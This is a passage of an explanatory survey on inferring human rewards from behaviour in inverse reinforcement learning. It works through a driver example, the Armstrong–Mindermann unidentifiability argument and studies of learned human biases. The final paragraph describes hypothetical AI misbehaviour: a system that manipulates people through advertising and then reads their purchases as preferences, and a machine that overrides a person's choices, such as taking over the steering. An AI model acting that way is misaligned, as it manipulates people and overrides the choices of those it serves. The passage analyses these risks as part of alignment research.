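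Step 3 is necessary because the person acts on what they perceive, which the recording doesn't show. Schultheis and colleagues recovered the costs from simulated movements and also applied the method to experimental data. In their examples, they treated the size of the noise as known and assumed that people plan around it as well as possible. This is reasonable for reaching with one's own arm, which people have practised all their lives, but much less so for using unfamiliar controls, where people make consistent errors as well as random ones. For example, the Lunar Lander players in the experiment by Hong and colleagues misjudged gravity.

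Carbone and Hey, Loomes and colleagues, and Caplin and colleagues each fitted more than one model to the same people's choices. But their participants were choosing a lottery or a sum of money for themselves, not teaching a machine. People who are teaching may deliberately act differently. For example, someone guiding a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop might keep the mug much further away than they normally would, to make it obvious that the arm should avoid the laptop. Under any of the four models, a learner that treats this as ordinary behaviour is likely to overestimate how much the person worries about the laptop.

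## Whether a deviation is a mistake or a preference

Suppose a driver has only one road to work, and the town could open a second one that takes a minute longer. A driver who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 per minute would use the new road on 27% of mornings. Whether the town should open it depends on why the driver would use it.

If the driver takes the new road by mistake, the town should leave it closed. With the old road worth 0 and the new one worth −1, opening it lowers the driver's average to 0.27 × (−1) = −0.27 minutes per morning. But perhaps the driver takes the new road on days when there is a letter to post along it, which an observer can't see. In the economists' derivation of the formula, such hidden wants follow a Gumbel distribution, here with a mean of zero. The driver then picks the better road for each day, and the average rises to

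ln(e⁰ + e⁻¹) = ln(1 + 1/e) = 0.31

The record is the same in both cases, however long it gets, but the advice to the town is the opposite.

### Three readings of one formula

Rawat and Rust contrast the economists' reading of the softmax formula with two from machine learning. Economists assume that choices vary because of preferences the observer cannot see. Maximum entropy IRL gives the demonstrator a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to the entropy of the choice distribution divided by β. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as a failure to optimise.

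The entropy for the two roads is 0.58, the difference between −0.27 and 0.31. The new road therefore has the same value under the economists' reading and the maximum entropy reading, but the two readings have different implications for what a machine could do for the driver. The table shows the minutes gained per morning compared with having only the old road.

| Why the driver's choices vary | The driver chooses | A machine takes the new road on a random 27% of mornings |
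|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Hidden wants | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| A liking for unpredictability | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The machine takes each road exactly as often as the driver did, but if the driver had letters to post, the machine goes past the postbox on the wrong days. A machine that always took the old road would score 0 in every row, so it would help only a driver whose deviations are mistakes.

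Few people seem to like being unpredictable, since most participants in the coin-flip experiments never paid to randomise. The remaining explanations for deviations are mistakes and hidden preferences, and both presumably apply to real drivers.

Economists often fit these models to judge policies, so the interpretation affects their conclusions. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car taxes, which found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. If a model treats all unexplained choices as preferences, every option a policy adds increases the policy's estimated benefit. A thousand equally good roads would be worth ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 minutes more than one road if the driver has hidden preferences, and nothing extra if the driver makes mistakes. The 6.9 minutes is hard to believe if most of the roads pass the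 same postbox.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Whether the driver makes mistakes or has letters to post, we have taken for granted that the driver would rather save time, other things being equal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour doesn't establish even this much if the learner has to infer the reward and the demonstrator model together. They make the task as easy as they can by telling the learner exactly what the person would do in every state. Their argument goes as follows, with "planner" as their word for a demonstrator model:

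1. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces that behaviour.
2. Every reward has a compatible planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always does what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. A learner with too many explanations would normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.
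4. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the person's behaviour if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
5. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a program for one of several absurd pairs. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
6. The right pair is probably a good deal more complicated, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones.

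Take the driver who chose the motorway on nineteen mornings and the river road on one, and treat the date as part of the state, so that nothing about the behaviour is random. Some compatible pairs are:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the driver did | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver did, 0 for anything else | Copy the driver, including the wrong turn |
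| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver did, 0 for anything else | Whatever the driver didn't do |
| The right planner, but with the sign of the reward flipped first | The true reward with its sign flipped | Look for the slowest route |

In the last row the two changes of sign cancel, so this pair predicts exactly the same trips as the right one.

Potential shaping is a milder problem because a learner can reduce it by observing the person in different environments. Here the learner already knows what the person would do everywhere, so more observation wouldn't help. Choosing a cautious policy doesn't rule out a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that for any policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

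### How much the argument from simplicity proves

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which "0" names the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs can do the conversions in steps 4 and 5. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement seems mild, since ordinary languages can flip a sign or find the largest number in a list in a line or two.

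A bigger gap is that an explanation can be almost as simple as another and still be far less probable. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If the conversions take 50 bits, an absurd pair could be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less probable than the simplest pair. So if the right pair were the simplest, inference with this prior might well find it. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 6, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

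They support the conjecture partly by pointing to the complexity of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner that captures this has to include the size of the effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. But the absurd pairs have to predict the same purchases, so they must include these effect sizes too. The comparison therefore depends on how much more information it takes to specify which parts of the behaviour reflect what the person wants.

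Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking out the reasonable pair of planner and reward takes a lot of information, because people judge rationality differently. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The second study is better evidence, although it may show only that there are several reasonable pairs, each of which might be fairly simple. If the shortest program for predicting a driver worked out routes from a list of the driver's wants, pointing to that list would take few extra bits. Christiano doubts that people are built like this, and describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes rather than rational planning plus noise.

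Other definitions of simplicity don't help much:

- Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner about as good as before, since it only has to run the behaviour. The other absurd pairs also survive if the planner can read the source code of the reward.
- Penalising only a complicated reward favours the reward that is zero everywhere. Penalising only a complicated planner favours the one that takes the highest immediate reward.
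- Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated excludes the first three pairs in the table, but a learner could use one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

The argument leaves open how much a learner has to assume beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that no observation can supply "normative assumptions". They note that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a small number will be enough.

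Modest assumptions rule out the absurd answers. If the reward can depend only on minutes and river views, it can't simply reward whatever the driver did. If the driver takes better roads more often than worse ones, the pair with flipped signs is impossible. All four demonstrator models in the earlier sections contain assumptions like these. But the assumptions fit both a driver who takes wrong turns and a driver who posts letters, so they don't settle whether to open the new road.

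### Why better predictions don't settle it

Christiano made a related point in 2015, without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open.

Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts perfectly, so accuracy can't be used to identify which entries are mistakes. Biology doesn't provide a standard either, since the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what the researcher was looking for. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

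Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour can even favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans, its accuracy may fall below 99%. The first model would also wrongly predict that the person continues the boring task after a shortcut to the goal appears.

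Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that the details of the work would reveal its purpose. But they point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. Here those would be the predictions about day 100 and the shortcut, although the learner needs some idea of the goal to know that these are the important cases.

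Their example of a smoker called Bob is harder to answer. Bob would continue to smoke even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behavior well in many hypothetical situations as well as real ones. People can still doubt the theory because they know something about addiction that isn't in the record of what Bob does.

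### Learning the biases from known rewards

A learner could obtain some of this outside knowledge by first watching people do tasks whose rewards it already knows. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with simulated demonstrators. They represented the planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy, and tried two ways of training it:

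- With known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.
- Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner. They then adjusted the network and the unknown rewards together on 8,000 tasks. This start builds in an assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

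Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Of the six basic demonstrators, one was optimal and one could plan only a short distance ahead. One overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and another underestimated it. The last two put too much weight on immediate rewards, and only one of them foresaw that it would keep doing so. Shah and colleagues also tested a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of demonstrators.

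| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learns from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network starts near optimal, then learns | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best overall averages. But for demonstrators without noise, it was hardly better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that the optimality assumption works in these cases because a biased demonstrator usually still ends up at the best square, which gives the machine most of the information it needs. An exact planner did better still, so the network's approximations reduced performance more than the biases did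 in these cases.

Learning from known rewards most clearly helped with the two noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards. It gave 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption.

When Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the machine earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, getting 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions right on new maps, compared with 63.6% with the near-optimal start. One would expect this failure from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it supports Christiano's point that predictive accuracy is the wrong guide.

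Both successful methods need outside information. The first requires the true rewards for some tasks, and the second requires knowing that the demonstrator is roughly competent. Both also assume that the person plans in the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, how someone drives may reveal little about how they choose a pension.

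For real people, tasks with known rewards are easiest to find in games, because the rules set the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, which gives the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The study can then infer how servers think serve direction affects their chances, given some restrictions on the form of their beliefs. It attributes their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. But if a server was also saving energy for the next set, the analysis could mistake that preference for a false belief.

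Rawat and Rust also mention a 2025 laboratory study that traced suboptimal choices to beliefs that differ from Bayes' rule, but they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't optimise perfectly, or on distinguishing this inability from irrational beliefs. Many recent IRL methods bypass the question by using observed transitions directly, which implicitly assumes that people know the true transition probabilities.

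### Naming the bias in advance

If a researcher already knows which bias to expect, the learner can estimate its strength along with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), which Skalse and Abate cite as an example of making IRL more realistic by hand. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. It explains why someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

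Steinhardt and Evans apply the idea to Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Suppose the work costs her 1 on the day she does it, and she gets a reward of 2.2 the day after. With k = 1, she compares:

- Work today: −1 + 2.2/2 = 0.10
- Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.2/3 = 0.23

She therefore puts it off until tomorrow, when she faces the same comparison. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, and 0.10 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper. An optimal planner who wanted the reward this much would work on the first day, because finishing late carries a small penalty.

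Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners on Alice's behaviour. The first assumed an optimal planner with an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the effort of writing it. When she finished the paper on the last day, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise. The second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

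A known bias can also help the learner, as it did with the short-sighted drivers merging into traffic. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards near it, while an optimist takes the risk and so reveals which reward is larger.

The outside information here is a psychological theory, which can be wrong for the person in question. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that explains the student's late nights of writing by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine given this reward might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

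Even with a correct theory of Alice's behavior, we still have to decide whether her impatience is a mistake or a preference. Suppose the learner has found that her reward is 2.2 and her k is 1. Steinhardt and Evans treat k as a bias, so on their view a helpful machine would get her to start earlier. Someone else could treat k as part of what Alice wants, because every day she really does prefer to relax now. The estimates of k and the reward are the same either way.

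Rawat and Rust describe a similar approach to limited attention, in which the learner infers a person's reward together with the cost of gathering information. If information is costly, a person who ignores some of it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The learner again needs a theory of what form that cost takes.

### Asking people, or looking inside

Asking the driver may be the simplest way to find out why they took the new road. A driver who had a letter to post will usually remember it, and will know more about this than any observer. The town could also offer a device that blocks the new road. A driver who takes wrong turns would gain 0.27 minutes per morning by accepting it, and one with letters to post would lose 0.31, so the driver's choice would be evidence of why they took the road.

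The driver's decision about the device is informative only if it is wiser than the decision at the junction. This condition can fail. For example, if Alice expects to write the paper tomorrow, she sees no reason to accept an earlier deadline, although it would help her. She may welcome the deadline if she foresees that she will put off the paper again.

Steinhardt and Evans mention a more general proposal, which is to rely on the choices people make after enough reflection, for example after taking time, consulting experts or trying out the options. A learner would then only have to predict this one kind of behaviour. The outside information is the person's own considered judgement and somebody's decision about how much reflection is enough. Steinhardt and Evans regard turning the proposal into practical, safe algorithms as an open problem.

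Armstrong and Mindermann explain why these judgements may be unstable. The order of questions can change what people say about their own values, and people are partly unaware of their own biases. Bob may therefore answer differently about whether he wants to smoke depending on what came before the question. This seems a serious problem for questions like Bob's, but a much smaller one for questions like whether somebody had a letter to post.

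A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is even better. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for. Working out the equivalent for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

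All these sources of information become less reliable if the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, where a system gets people to buy a product and then infers from the purchases that they like it. They also show that a machine's objective can favor overriding an imperfect person's choices, because bringing those choices closer to the optimum under the inferred reward counts as a gain. If a machine has classified the driver's trips on the new road as mistakes, it will calculate that taking over the steering saves 0.27 minutes per morning. But the driver loses 0.31 minutes if the trips were for posting letters.
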